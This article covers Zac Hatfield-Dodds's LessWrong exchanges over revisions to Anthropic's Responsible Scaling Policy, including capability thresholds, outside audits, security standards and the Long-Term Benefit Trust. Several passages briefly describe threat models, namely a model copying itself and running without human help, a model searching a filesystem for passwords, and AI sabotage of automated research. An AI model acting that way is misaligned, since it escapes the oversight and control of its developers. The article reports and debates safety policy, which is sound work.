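# Zac Hatfield-Dodds on the revisions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

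## Anthropic's scaling policy and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's part in the debate

Zac Hatfield-Dodds is a member of technical staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Since at least 2024 he has argued in public with critics of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary, published framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic first issued the policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Most of the argument takes place on LessWrong, a forum whose users have long discussed AI risk. Critics there say the revisions weakened the original promises, and some add that Anthropic abandoned those promises once they became too burdensome to keep.

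Hatfield-Dodds disagrees that updating a policy amounts to violating it. In a comment on version 3, which Anthropic (2026) released in February of that year, he called the two "completely different actions". He objected to version 2 because following it "would not actually lead to good outcomes", not because it cost too much. These are his personal opinions (his LessWrong profile includes the words "views my own"), and he is a technical employee, not an executive. He joined the company halfway through a PhD on software testing and verification.

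### How the 2023 policy worked

The original policy was a set of if-then commitments, meaning promises to take specified precautions if a model reached a specified capability or test result. Anthropic would test a model, compare the result with a threshold, apply the matching safeguards, and pause if those safeguards were not ready.

During training and fine-tuning, Anthropic had to check a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also had to check every three months, since better fine-tuning and tools can make an existing model more capable. Effective compute counts gains in algorithms as well as in hardware, so using three times the computing power three times as efficiently is a ninefold increase. Hatfield-Dodds once quoted this schedule on LessWrong, with the page number, in response to someone's summary of it, and remarked that "checking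 the primary source is so easy".

The results then had to stay clear of a threshold. One threshold in the 2023 version was autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic tested for it with tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that the tests should detect danger while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of the threshold. Because tests were due at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model that passed one could not, in theory, reach the dangerous level through scaling before the next. But Anthropic conceded in October 2024 that its measurement techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

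A model that crossed a threshold needed stronger protection. Anthropic grouped its security and deployment safeguards into numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher tiers for more dangerous models. Security safeguards protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft, while deployment safeguards keep users from getting dangerous help from the model. In 2023 the ASL label applied to both models and safeguards, but since October 2024 Anthropic has used it only for safeguards.

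Anthropic had to pause both development and deployment if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did, as Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) when explaining why it later changed course. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still summarised the 2023 document as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The commitment to pause gave the policy its force, and much of the later dispute is about how easily Anthropic can avoid ever having to pause.

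The Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated Anthropic employee, is responsible for carrying out the policy. In the current version, the officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions, receives reports of noncompliance and makes judgement calls about what the policy means. To change the policy, the chief executive and the officer propose a new text, and Anthropic's board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body separate from the company's shareholders that can appoint board members. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences. Anthropic can therefore amend every promise in the RSP by its own procedure, and Hatfield-Dodds's distinction between updating and violating the policy assumes that procedure.

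Anthropic lists nine versions up to July 2026:

- **1.0 (19 September 2023):** the original policy.
- **2.0 (15 October 2024):** a rewrite with new capability thresholds and less prescriptive rules for tests and safeguards.
- **2.1 (31 March 2025):** additional thresholds for weapons development and for automated AI research.
- **2.2 (14 May 2025):** a narrower set of insiders against whom ASL-3 security must protect.
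- **3.0 (24 February 2026):** a second rewrite, which separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.
- **3.1 (2 April 2026):** a clearer definition of the automated-research threshold.
- **3.2 (29 April 2026):** power for the LTBT to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.
- **3.3 (26 May 2026):** a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
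- **3.4 (8 July 2026):** another revision of the automated-research threshold, and a smaller guaranteed readership inside Anthropic for fully unredacted risk reports.

### Hatfield-Dodds's role

Hatfield-Dodds often posted Anthropic's documents on LessWrong. These included the company's "Core Views on AI Safety", the 2023 announcement titled "Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy & Long-Term Benefit Trust", and the remarks on the policy that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prepared for the UK AI Safety Summit. When Jack Clark, who led the policy team, was too unwell to answer a reader, Hatfield-Dodds posted Clark's answer for him, noting that Clark had written it. Hatfield-Dodds has also explained the policy outside the forum, in the episode *Zac Hatfield-Dodds* from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies.

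Hatfield-Dodds posted the policy, but Anthropic credited the drafting to its leaders, including its chief executive, in a letter about SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. A reader quoted that letter in the comments on *Asks for Anthropic*, a 2024 LessWrong post by Zach Stein-Perlman. The same comments contain Hatfield-Dodds's fullest account of what it is like to defend the company in public.

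### The 2024 exchange over confidentiality

Stein-Perlman, who was pressing AI companies to improve their safety practices, had about twenty requests for Anthropic. He thought it was the best of the leading companies on safety and the most likely to listen to him. He sent most of the list to Hatfield-Dodds two weeks before publishing it as *Asks for Anthropic*. Several items concerned the RSP. Stein-Perlman wanted stronger ASL-3 safeguards and asked why Anthropic had raised the bar for autonomous capabilities "quietly", without officially updating the policy. He also asked for outside audits of models and for publication of the agreement behind the LTBT. He wanted Anthropic to encourage its staff to discuss their views with outsiders, as long as they kept its secrets and made clear that they were not speaking for the company.

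Hatfield-Dodds replied that he already felt welcome to do this, but that avoiding misleading anyone while keeping confidences "takes way more effort than you might think". He routinely showed comments to several colleagues and redrafted them before posting, including this reply. He compared the task to having a long conversation about AI risk without revealing anything about LessWrong, anything learned from it, or anything that would even hint at what is on the site. Every claim and piece of jargon would need an independent public source.

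He also wrote that a "loud minority" made AI safety circles "the most hostile and least charitable environment" he spent any time in, and that people there would treat a speaker as a liar over a slip of memory or a misreading. He understood why many colleagues stayed away, but he kept taking part because he occasionally learned something and thought it important to share his perspective.

Hatfield-Dodds said many of the requests were impossible for now; for example, no auditors for AI safety existed yet. He strongly supported keeping details of how Anthropic trains its models private. He also saw little use in telling Anthropic to do more of something, because the company had generally thought about it and settled on "our best available tradeoff at the moment". Still, in many cases he would be happy to see Anthropic share more.

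Given this account, it is reasonable to treat the wording of his other comments on the subject as deliberate. They are personal, but colleagues have often seen them first. Readers can infer very little from his silence on a point. In a later comment, Hatfield-Dodds acknowledged having seen a certain message, declined to discuss it because of the confidentiality policy, and warned readers not to take the rest of the comment as a hint either way.

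### How readers replied

One reader of *Asks for Anthropic*, who worked in policy, sympathised. This reader wrote that people who have never worked under strict secrecy, such as in national defence, probably have no idea how stressful it is, and that fewer employees will be willing to speak up if those who do are treated harshly.

Another reader granted that the process might be exhausting but objected that the RSP left Anthropic's response to an alarming test result largely to the company's discretion. Since Anthropic is making decisions on behalf of everyone, the reader argued, it owes everyone a much clearer picture of what it would do. This reader had criticised Anthropic several times and had been told that things would look better to somebody who knew what was happening behind the scenes, which an outsider cannot check. The objection is strong because it holds even if Hatfield-Dodds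 is entirely sincere. His own reply, for example, gave the verdict "our best available tradeoff" without the reasoning behind it. A further commenter shared the reader's worry, having lost a good deal of faith in corporate self-governance, and looked to governments instead.

Adam Scholl guessed that defending Anthropic was stressful mostly because its plan was "so hard to defend, due to making little sense". As he understood it, the company meant to build a mind vastly smarter than any human and to keep things safe through "periodic vibe checks" on whether its staff felt uneasy yet. Raemon, a moderator of the forum, thought this summary was unfair but had a grain of truth.

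Scholl conceded that summarizing the whole RSP in one sentence had probably been a mistake, but he still defended the sentence. He argued that nobody understands the models well enough to look for the dangerous properties directly, so testers look for distant proxies. For example, whether a model can search a filesystem for passwords is a partial proxy for whether it could replicate itself. In his view, the testers end up with a general impression of how worrying the model seems, and the policy's language about what to do next is so hedged that it "barely constrains" the company.

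Scholl was guessing at Hatfield-Dodds's state of mind, and other readers argued over the guess without settling it. One held that communicating so carefully would be stressful whatever the merits of the plan. Another answered that someone accused of theft has a much easier time if he can show the books. The criticism of the policy deserves more weight, since anyone can check it against the text. The 2023 version bound Anthropic to a testing timetable and a pause, which is more than a vibe check. But much depended on judgement, and in version 3.4 the Responsible Scaling Officer still decides how to interpret the policy.

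Ben Pace respected Hatfield-Dodds's effort and blamed his employers. Anthropic staff had told Pace that they wanted to say more about how the RSP might change or improve, but could not. Pace thought that rules covering even safety policy went well beyond protecting trade secrets, and he raised the possibility that Anthropic's leaders had made them so strict partly to keep people like Hatfield-Dodds out of public argument.

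An Anthropic employee, very probably Hatfield-Dodds, replied in the *Asks for Anthropic* thread that everyone involved in setting the rules saw the added difficulty as a drawback, not a benefit, but that "confidential-by-default is the only viable policy". The employee gave two reasons. One was the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each release a piece of information, so the person most mistaken about the risk decides for all of them. The other was that truths are entangled, so a listener can work out a secret from related facts that look harmless. Hatfield-Dodds has since written under his own name that he still endorses the confidentiality policy.

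That is a decent argument against letting each employee choose what to disclose, but it does much less to justify how little the company discloses as a whole. The next commenter in the thread pressed this point, arguing that if secrecy has to be the default, Anthropic should work harder to find what it can publish and should have staff whose job includes answering critics' questions directly.

### Paraphrase and disputed promises

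Some of the ill feeling came from disagreement about what Anthropic had promised. A reader of *Asks for Anthropic* asked for cases in which people had treated Anthropic employees as liars over a misunderstanding. Someone suggested the supposed commitment not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, saying Anthropic had never made it. Another commenter disputed that, citing reports from Moskovitz, a major investor in Anthropic, and Gwern, a writer on AI, that the chief executive had told each of them privately that the company would not advance the frontier. People still disagreed about whether this counted as a commitment. Unlike those private conversations, the RSP's successive versions are public and dated, so quoting them can settle much of the disagreement about the policy.

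Hatfield-Dodds has his own complaint about careless quotation, from a discussion unrelated to the RSP. He had denied that AI safety was "swamped with billions of undeployed dollars", and had to clarify that he was describing the present and that funding could still grow greatly soon. He asked people to be careful in describing what he had said, because "loose paraphrases" had been a problem for him before and were "a strong disincentive from any public engagement". He was similarly reluctant in his comment on version 3 of the policy, where he offered to read concrete suggestions for improving it and to argue inside Anthropic for any he agreed with, but thought it unlikely that public engagement would be a good use of his time and energy.

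## The October 2024 rewrite and the dispute over outside audits

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic replaced the original policy with version 2.0. The new version kept the central promise but changed most of the rules for deciding when a model is dangerous and which safeguards are adequate. The company wrote in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that, after a year with the first version, it had learned it needed more flexibility and a better way to track its own compliance.

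| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Full round of tests | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| Autonomy | Success on at least half of a class of two-to-eight-hour tasks triggered ASL-3 | A similar level of ability is a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation |
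| AI research | No separate threshold | A new threshold, which triggers at least ASL-3 security |
| Judging a model | Test scores | A written case that the model is well short of every threshold |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Specific measures | A duty to show that the chosen measures are good enough |

### What changed in the text

Anthropic said the three-month interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. They had also missed the deadline once, by three days. Stein-Perlman, in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, thought a six-month interval was fine for now, though he expected to be less comfortable with it once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster.

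Stein-Perlman objected to the word "routinely". Under version 2.0, Anthropic routinely makes a quick check of whether a model is due for full testing, but the policy sets no interval for it. If Anthropic checked after five and a half months and again two months later, the full tests would start late. Evan Hubinger, who works on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and helped with the update, could not see the problem, since the policy already called for full tests at least every six months. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was surely the intention. He was mostly annoyed that the loose wording made it harder to say what Anthropic had "clearly committed to" when he compared companies.

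The change to the autonomy threshold was more substantial. Anthropic explained that it had picked this trigger to have some threshold in place while it worked out the threats. It now believed that a model with these abilities would not need ASL-3 safeguards. The changelog gives no reason for this belief.

A model crosses the new AI research threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it causes a "dramatic acceleration" in effective compute, which Anthropic set at roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year. That is about two years of growth at the earlier rate. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power behind frontier models grew about 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and that improvements after training were worth roughly threefold, which multiply to about 35-fold a year.

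Stein-Perlman had some small concerns about this. Nobody can observe effective compute directly, so Anthropic has to infer it from noisy benchmarks. By the time it has observed a year of 1,000-fold growth, progress will already be faster than that. The threshold is also further off than "twice the normal rate" suggests, because hardware supplies about 40% of the usual growth on a logarithmic scale. If hardware keeps its usual pace, everything else has to speed up 2.7 times to double the total (0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 ≈ 2).

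The 2023 version named measures for ASL-3 security, such as centralised storage of model weights, limits on queries per set of credentials, and physical sweeps of the premises. Version 2.0 instead requires Anthropic to show that it is "highly protected" against most attackers. These include criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic or the ten or so non-state groups with comparable resources. For deployment, Anthropic has to show that its safeguards withstand persistent attempts at misuse. It published its actual plans separately and called them non-binding. Stein-Perlman liked that it published them, because he thought a company that would not commit to specific measures should at least share its plans.

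### Weaker or vaguer

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, criticised the new policy as weaker and vaguer than the old one. On this view, the policy demanded less of Anthropic and also made it harder for anyone to tell what the company was obliged to do.

One commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* assessed item by item whether the new policy was weaker. The commenter considered the AI research threshold weaker because it was much higher than the autonomy threshold it replaced, and the deployment standard somewhat weaker. The commenter found the weapons threshold about the same, except that it might leave out moderately sophisticated non-state groups, and the security standard no weaker. The commenter agreed that the policy as a whole was vaguer, but said the old one had also been imprecise. For example, the old policy set a 50% pass mark for autonomy but suggested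 elsewhere that the tasks were only illustrative.

SaferAI's score for Anthropic also fell, from a higher figure in October 2024 to 35% in July 2025, though Anthropic still ranked first among the companies. Semafor reported that SaferAI had scored 65 criteria, from 0% for a principle missing from a company's framework to 100% for exemplary practice, and that the October 2024 scores covered earlier frameworks. Anthropic had amended the policy twice more by July 2025, so version 2.0 may not explain the whole drop.

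Some of the criticism did not hold up in the discussion. Stein-Perlman at first dismissed the new security standard as talk about "security themes" rather than a real if-then commitment. He thought it was very far from passing the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical of catastrophic risk. A policy passes the test if it would be sufficient even at a company whose leaders did not take the danger seriously.

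Ryan Greenblatt replied that Anthropic had indeed abandoned various specifics, but that the new standard was more precise about the most important things, which were the attackers Anthropic must defend against and how it must check that the defence works. He agreed that the standard would still fail the LeCun test, because its guidance on auditing was too loose. Stein-Perlman changed his mind, writing that nobody yet knows which protections will turn out best, so a promise to implement particular ones would waste resources. He added that strong versions of the more general kind of commitment "require external auditing".

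He withdrew another charge altogether, one he had made earlier in *Asks for Anthropic*. He had accused Anthropic of relabeling the 2023 policy's autonomy threshold as a mere "yellow line" in its test report on Claude 3 Opus. Hubinger explained that staff used "yellow line" for the test score beyond which they could no longer rule out that a model had reached the actual threshold, the "red line".

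Another commenter reread the 2023 text and found it confusing but consistent with Hubinger's account. The red line was success on more than half of a broad class of tasks, and the five tasks in the appendix were examples of that class. So Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, though the commenter thought the five tasks gave poor early warning. If they were a fair sample, a model that could do just over half of the class would fail at least three of the five almost half the time. Anthropic may have offset this by counting a task as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries. Stein-Perlman apologised and corrected the claim everywhere he remembered making it in public.

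A reader of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the LessWrong copy of the company's announcement, objected more broadly. The reader argued that each if-then commitment in the 2023 version was triggered by the result of a specified test, but was now triggered by the personal judgement of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who had just become Responsible Scaling Officer. The reader added that a chief executive has an enormous incentive to deploy.

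Another commenter checked both texts and found that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, or required Anthropic to design them before training. Under the new policy, Amodei and Kaplan cannot simply declare a model safe, because staff must first write a report arguing that the model falls well short of the thresholds. The critic, who had been reading quickly, retracted both points and apologised.

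The critic still held that the condition for acting had become less objective. The old policy set out what Anthropic would do "if an evaluation threshold triggers", and for autonomy it included a pass mark. Version 2.0 replaced this with an internal process that it mostly does not describe. The critic suspected that Anthropic had been "crudely eyeballing the risk" all along, but was disappointed to see it write that subjectivity into the policy.

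Version 2.0 supports the point, since it leaves the "ultimate determination" to Amodei and Kaplan. The board and the LTBT learn of the decision before a model's release but do not vote on it. Another reader wondered why Anthropic had not given the decision to the board or the LTBT, and guessed that the LTBT would know too little or act too slowly.

Version 2.0 is, however, stricter than its predecessor in one respect. If Anthropic cannot make a convincing case that a model is well short of a threshold, it must treat the model as having crossed that threshold, even if no test has shown danger. The value of this requirement depends on whether the people judging the case are willing to reject it.

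### Could anyone audit Anthropic?

Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic could not settle every safeguard in advance. But he argued that this made the procedure for approving safeguards "super important", and that the procedure was little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. He wrote that a more ambitious approach would involve strong third-party auditing.

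Hatfield-Dodds answered that he knew of no third party that could perform such an audit. He cited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, which had itself disclaimed that role. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to asking outside experts for feedback on its capability and safeguards reports, and that it was funding new evaluators to help the field grow. He thought an audit was, for the moment, "a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition", using LessWrong's term for a choice that people argue for as though it were available when it is not.

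He had raised the practical difficulties a few months earlier, in reply to *Asks for Anthropic*. He asked how a company should choose among auditors if dozens of organisations want the role and none has official standing, and what access they should get before a model's release. Testers may want a "helpful-only" model, one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, but Hatfield-Dodds doubted that they all had good enough security to keep the access keys from leaking. Leaked or shared access had already led to serious abuse. He also asked how a company should decide "who gets to say what about the testing", especially if an auditor has different priorities and considers a different level or kind of risk unacceptable.

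Stein-Perlman's original request had partly answered the question of whom to choose by naming METR and the British and American AI Safety Institutes. The question about security is harder to dismiss. The question about conflicting priorities is a weaker objection, because an auditor who always shared the company's view of acceptable risk would add little.

The feedback that Hatfield-Dodds offered as the realistic alternative is much less than an audit. Version 2.0 commits Anthropic to seeking outside views on its reports and the executives' conclusions, but mainly to improve its future methods. On high-stakes questions, the executives will "likely" seek those views before they decide. In 2024 Anthropic had shared its assessment methods with both AI Safety Institutes and some independent experts, and it noted that this did not imply their endorsement.

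Stein-Perlman replied that Hatfield-Dodds had misread METR's position. He wrote that METR was keen to try auditing, but had previously worked under non-disclosure agreements and without the access a proper evaluation needs. Anthropic could promise METR better access before release and let it publish what it found. He did not know whether this would turn out well, but he thought Anthropic "could be trying much harder". He added that testing a model for dangerous capabilities is only one kind of audit. An outside body could also examine a company's security or check whether the company had followed its own procedures, although a procedural audit would not show whether the models were safe.

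A METR staff member then joined in and partly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds. The staff member said METR lacked the capacity to promise every leading company a thorough evaluation at short notice, which was "understandably annoying" for the companies. METR also did not want to discourage competitors or give companies an unearned reputation for safety. It had written the statement Hatfield-Dodds cited partly to correct the belief that it officially oversaw all the labs.

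But the staff member thought that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. Much useful work would take little of METR's time, such as commenting on a draft policy, going through a checklist of good testing practices, or placing a METR employee inside a company to observe. The staff member said it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic would love more oversight but couldn't find anyone to provide it. If Anthropic agreed to regular evaluations and METR then missed one, METR would expect to say publicly that it was at fault.

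METR had an interest in getting more access, so its view of the bottleneck is not neutral. But it was the only example Hatfield-Dodds had given, and its reply leaves him with the narrower claim that nobody in 2024 could have supplied every leading company with a full audit on demand. Partial audits were possible, and in version 2.0 Anthropic promised to commission one, a third-party review of its procedural compliance, about once a year. As of September 2025, Hatfield-Dodds had not replied in the thread to Stein-Perlman or to METR.

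### Outside review since 2024

The promised annual review covers only whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy, not whether its decisions were sound. An internal review in 2024 shows what such a check can find. Besides the three-day delay, Anthropic found that it had swapped out some placeholder tests, had run others without standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the required safety buffer. It judged the risk from all of these to be minimal. Its public log of policy updates lists no completed third-party review up to May 2026, although one could have taken place without being logged. The promise remains in version 3.4.

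Version 3 added something closer to what Stein-Perlman had asked for. Under section 3.6, outside reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of an Anthropic risk report and publish their assessment of its reasoning, conclusions and redactions. Much of the section reads like answers to the questions Hatfield-Dodds asked in 2024. Reviewers must know how dangerous-capability tests can mislead, must not depend entirely on the goodwill of AI companies, and must have no financial or close personal ties to Anthropic. Anthropic may withhold material from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. However, the policy does not promise them access to the models.

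Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because "there are no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice". Hatfield-Dodds had given much the same reason almost two years earlier.

The review is compulsory only when the risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automated research. GovAI calls this "a very high bar".

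The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, credits Anthropic for its commitments to third-party audits. It also finds that the leading companies' frameworks, including Anthropic's, sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

The LTBT can also ask for a review in other cases. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the LTBT had not done so for the August 2026 risk report. He wrote that if he were a trustee, he would at minimum ask for one next time.

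## The 2025 charges of broken commitments and the conditions for resigning

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with ASL-3 safeguards. The company could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Critics soon accused Anthropic of dropping one promise and weakening another just before the release.

### The promise to define ASL-4

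In 2023 Anthropic promised to stay one safety level ahead by defining its ASL-4 evaluations before it trained an ASL-3 model. It did not try to define every level in advance because the higher levels were for systems that nobody had built. Garrison Lovely (2025) reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had released Opus 4 without keeping this promise.

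Anthropic had in fact withdrawn the promise on 31 March, in version 2.1. It explained in the changelog that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so it would instead reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Lovely's word "quietly" is partly fair, because Anthropic mentions the new promise on its public page of updates but not the one it replaced.

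When Mikhail Samin cited the article on LessWrong, Evan Hubinger replied that the charge was false. He wrote that the policy clearly specified ASL-4 thresholds ("CBRN-4" and "AI R&D-4") and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both and ruled them out. Samin apologised. Lovely then answered that the thresholds existed, but that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was approaching them. He meant that Anthropic had changed its commitment, not that it had abandoned ASL-4.

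The text supports Lovely. CBRN-4 is the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic expects this threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards but leaves describing them to a future update. AI R&D-4, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, requires only ASL-3 security despite its number, along with a written case that the company has dealt with the risks from misaligned models.

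A spokesperson told Lovely that Anthropic could not update the policy "at any time", because it has a defined process for doing so. Anthropic had used that process about seven weeks before the release. One LessWrong commenter thought treating commitments as things to change later "seems to cheapen the term".

### The narrower security standard

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the second charge, that Anthropic reduced the threats ASL-3 security had to protect against on 14 May, eight days before it announced its ASL-3 protections. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 also excludes any insider who has access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights".

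Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the weapons risk at this level comes mostly from many users getting past a model's safeguards, not from theft of the model. It also argued that the risk from automated research comes mostly from sabotage by the AI. Greenblatt had some sympathy for the first argument but rejected the second, because a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

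He also doubted that the change was minor. Outsiders did not know how many employees had this kind of access, and it could be a large share of the technical staff. He was sceptical that Anthropic could, in that case, still keep out organised criminals, who often break in by hacking an insider.

The timing made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one, in which case the company might have been out of compliance before the change. He also offered innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. His broader complaint was that the public had to take the company's word for it.

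Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, later argued that Anthropic was violating the standard because staff at its data-centre providers could probably steal the weights. An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as he knew, the company was highly protected against provider staff without authorised access to the weights. He promised to push for clearer wording.

Hatfield-Dodds is not known to have commented in any of these threads, and his absence is not evidence that he agreed with the critics or was avoiding them.

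### The "written lines"

That autumn he did respond to a much broader attack, a LessWrong essay arguing that Anthropic's leading researchers had acted as "moderate accelerationists". According to the essay, they had sped up AI development twice, first by rapidly scaling the GPT models at OpenAI and then by founding a competitor, and nothing they did later could make up for it.

Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he had joined Anthropic in 2021 because he thought it was an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well, and that he still thought so. He added that he would quit if he changed his mind or if Anthropic crossed any of his "written lines".

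He thought many of the essay's factual claims were wrong, but gave few details. He did not consider two of its sources, the journalist Karen Hao and the physicist Max Tegmark, reliable on Anthropic. He also disagreed with its author about whether Anthropic had published any important safety research, and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. He said little more because he found the essay too one-sided, and he regretted not having the time or energy for a fuller answer. Readers cannot check the part of his reasoning that rests on non-public information.

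When a reader asked what the written lines were, Hatfield-Dodds said they were personal commitments he wrote down before joining, or later when a new topic such as the RSP or the LTBT came up. Some are "hard", meaning he would leave if a particular event happened. Others are "soft", meaning he would leave if, in his best judgement, something had become true. A soft line may also specify how he should make that judgement. In particular, he won't count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to avoid leaving or speaking out.

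He was not comfortable giving a full or exact list, but he published four examples:

- "If I thought that Anthropic was on net bad for the world." This is plainly a matter of judgement.
- "If the LTBT was abolished without a good replacement." The abolition would be an event, though he would still have to judge the replacement.
- "Severe or willful violation of our RSP, or misleading the public about it." This mixes facts about what Anthropic did with judgements about how serious it was and what its leaders intended.
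- "Losing trust in the integrity of leadership." This again depends on his own view.

He did not label them hard or soft.

### What would count as a violation

The RSP condition is worded "severe or willful", which taken literally is very strict, because it covers serious violations that were accidental and deliberate ones that were small. Anthropic wrote that its three-day delay in testing in 2024 had let its teams improve the tests. If the teams missed the deadline on purpose, that was a willful violation, though a trivial one. Hatfield-Dodds stayed, so he presumably means something more serious.

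Greenblatt asked whether "severe or willful" also applied to the other half of the sentence, about misleading the public, or whether any misleading statement would be enough. He said that in his experience the public, and perhaps Anthropic's employees even more so, had been misled about the RSP "somewhat willfully". His example was an important, well-known misconception that was convenient for Anthropic's leaders and that they had not corrected. He did not say what the misconception was, and he did not consider it a severe violation.

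Greenblatt's example might already meet the condition on the broad reading, but on the narrow one it would depend on whether the leaders had left the misconception alone on purpose. Hatfield-Dodds didn't respond to the question or the claim about employees, and Greenblatt had told him he didn't have to. In 2026 Hatfield-Dodds gave "knowingly misleading content in a risk report" as an example of a serious violation. That fits the narrow reading better, but it doesn't settle which reading is correct, because an example of a serious case doesn't show whether lesser cases would also count.

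The condition governs only Hatfield-Dodds's own resignation, so he alone decides whether it has been met, and he is free to read the policy differently from Anthropic. Under version 2.2, if the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the wording in the next update. The people whose conduct might be in question could therefore also decide what the policy had meant.

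An outsider would find it hard to apply the condition to the May 2025 charges. Anthropic dropped the ASL-4 promise by changing the policy, and it recorded the change in the changelog. The security change would matter more if, as Greenblatt suspected, the company had knowingly fallen short of the old standard. But that depends on the state of Anthropic's security in early May and what its leaders knew, and neither is public.

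In the discussion of the security change, Greenblatt also said he did not expect clear-cut, deliberate breaches of procedure. He predicted that Anthropic's leaders would instead do whatever they thought best by working within the policy's loose wording, editing the policy in defensible ways, or openly loosening it and blaming less careful competitors. If he is right, the RSP condition protects against a kind of misconduct that the leaders have little need to commit. The conditions about Anthropic's overall effect and its leaders' integrity would have to cover the rest, including a bad change made by the proper procedure.

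### Does the LTBT have real influence?

Greenblatt raised a similar problem with the LTBT condition, which mentions only the LTBT's abolition and so would not be triggered if the LTBT were ineffective. He thought the LTBT was not exercising meaningful oversight, that Anthropic's leaders had strong control over board appointments, and that this was not on course to change.

Hatfield-Dodds replied that it was "simply false" that the leaders controlled appointments. The LTBT holds a special class of shares that entitles it to appoint a majority of the board, and changing this requires the LTBT's approval or extremely difficult amendments. He trusted the current leaders, but thought it extremely important to have a binding mechanism that would still work as the financial stakes rose and new people took over. The LTBT also has a say in RSP changes and sees reports on new models early, which he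 considered meaningful oversight by a body meant to be a backstop rather than a day-to-day manager. He had seen no problems with it.

Greenblatt accepted that the LTBT had the legal power and said he had meant its influence in practice. He pointed to an article in *Time* in which Anthropic's general counsel appeared to reassure investors that the LTBT's influence was limited. He thought the article was misleading, but that it was a bad sign Anthropic had not corrected it. The people the LTBT chose for the board did not reassure him either, because they were part-time and lacked the expertise for serious oversight.

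They also disagreed about delays. Hatfield-Dodds said that the LTBT could appoint directors from a certain date but had no deadline for doing so, and that taking a few months to find the right person was fine. All five board seats and four of a possible five places on the LTBT were full. Greenblatt withdrew the suggestion of a deadline, but believed that for almost a year the LTBT had been able to choose one more director, which would give it a majority. Hatfield-Dodds had written in 2024 that the LTBT would have appointed most of the board "from late this year", which had still not happened if Greenblatt was right.

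Another commenter, who had prepared presentations for company boards, thought unfilled seats were weak evidence. A board might, for example, be waiting for a good candidate to sell shares in a competitor while keeping a list of people it could appoint in an emergency.

Hatfield-Dodds found these discussions "very deeply frustrating". He had served on non-profit boards and related committees for about a decade, and thought that almost nobody on the forum understood how such structures normally work or why people design them that way. Greenblatt conceded that he had no particular expertise in corporate governance, but thought that even a well-functioning ordinary board would be nowhere near adequate for a company building AI that could transform the world.

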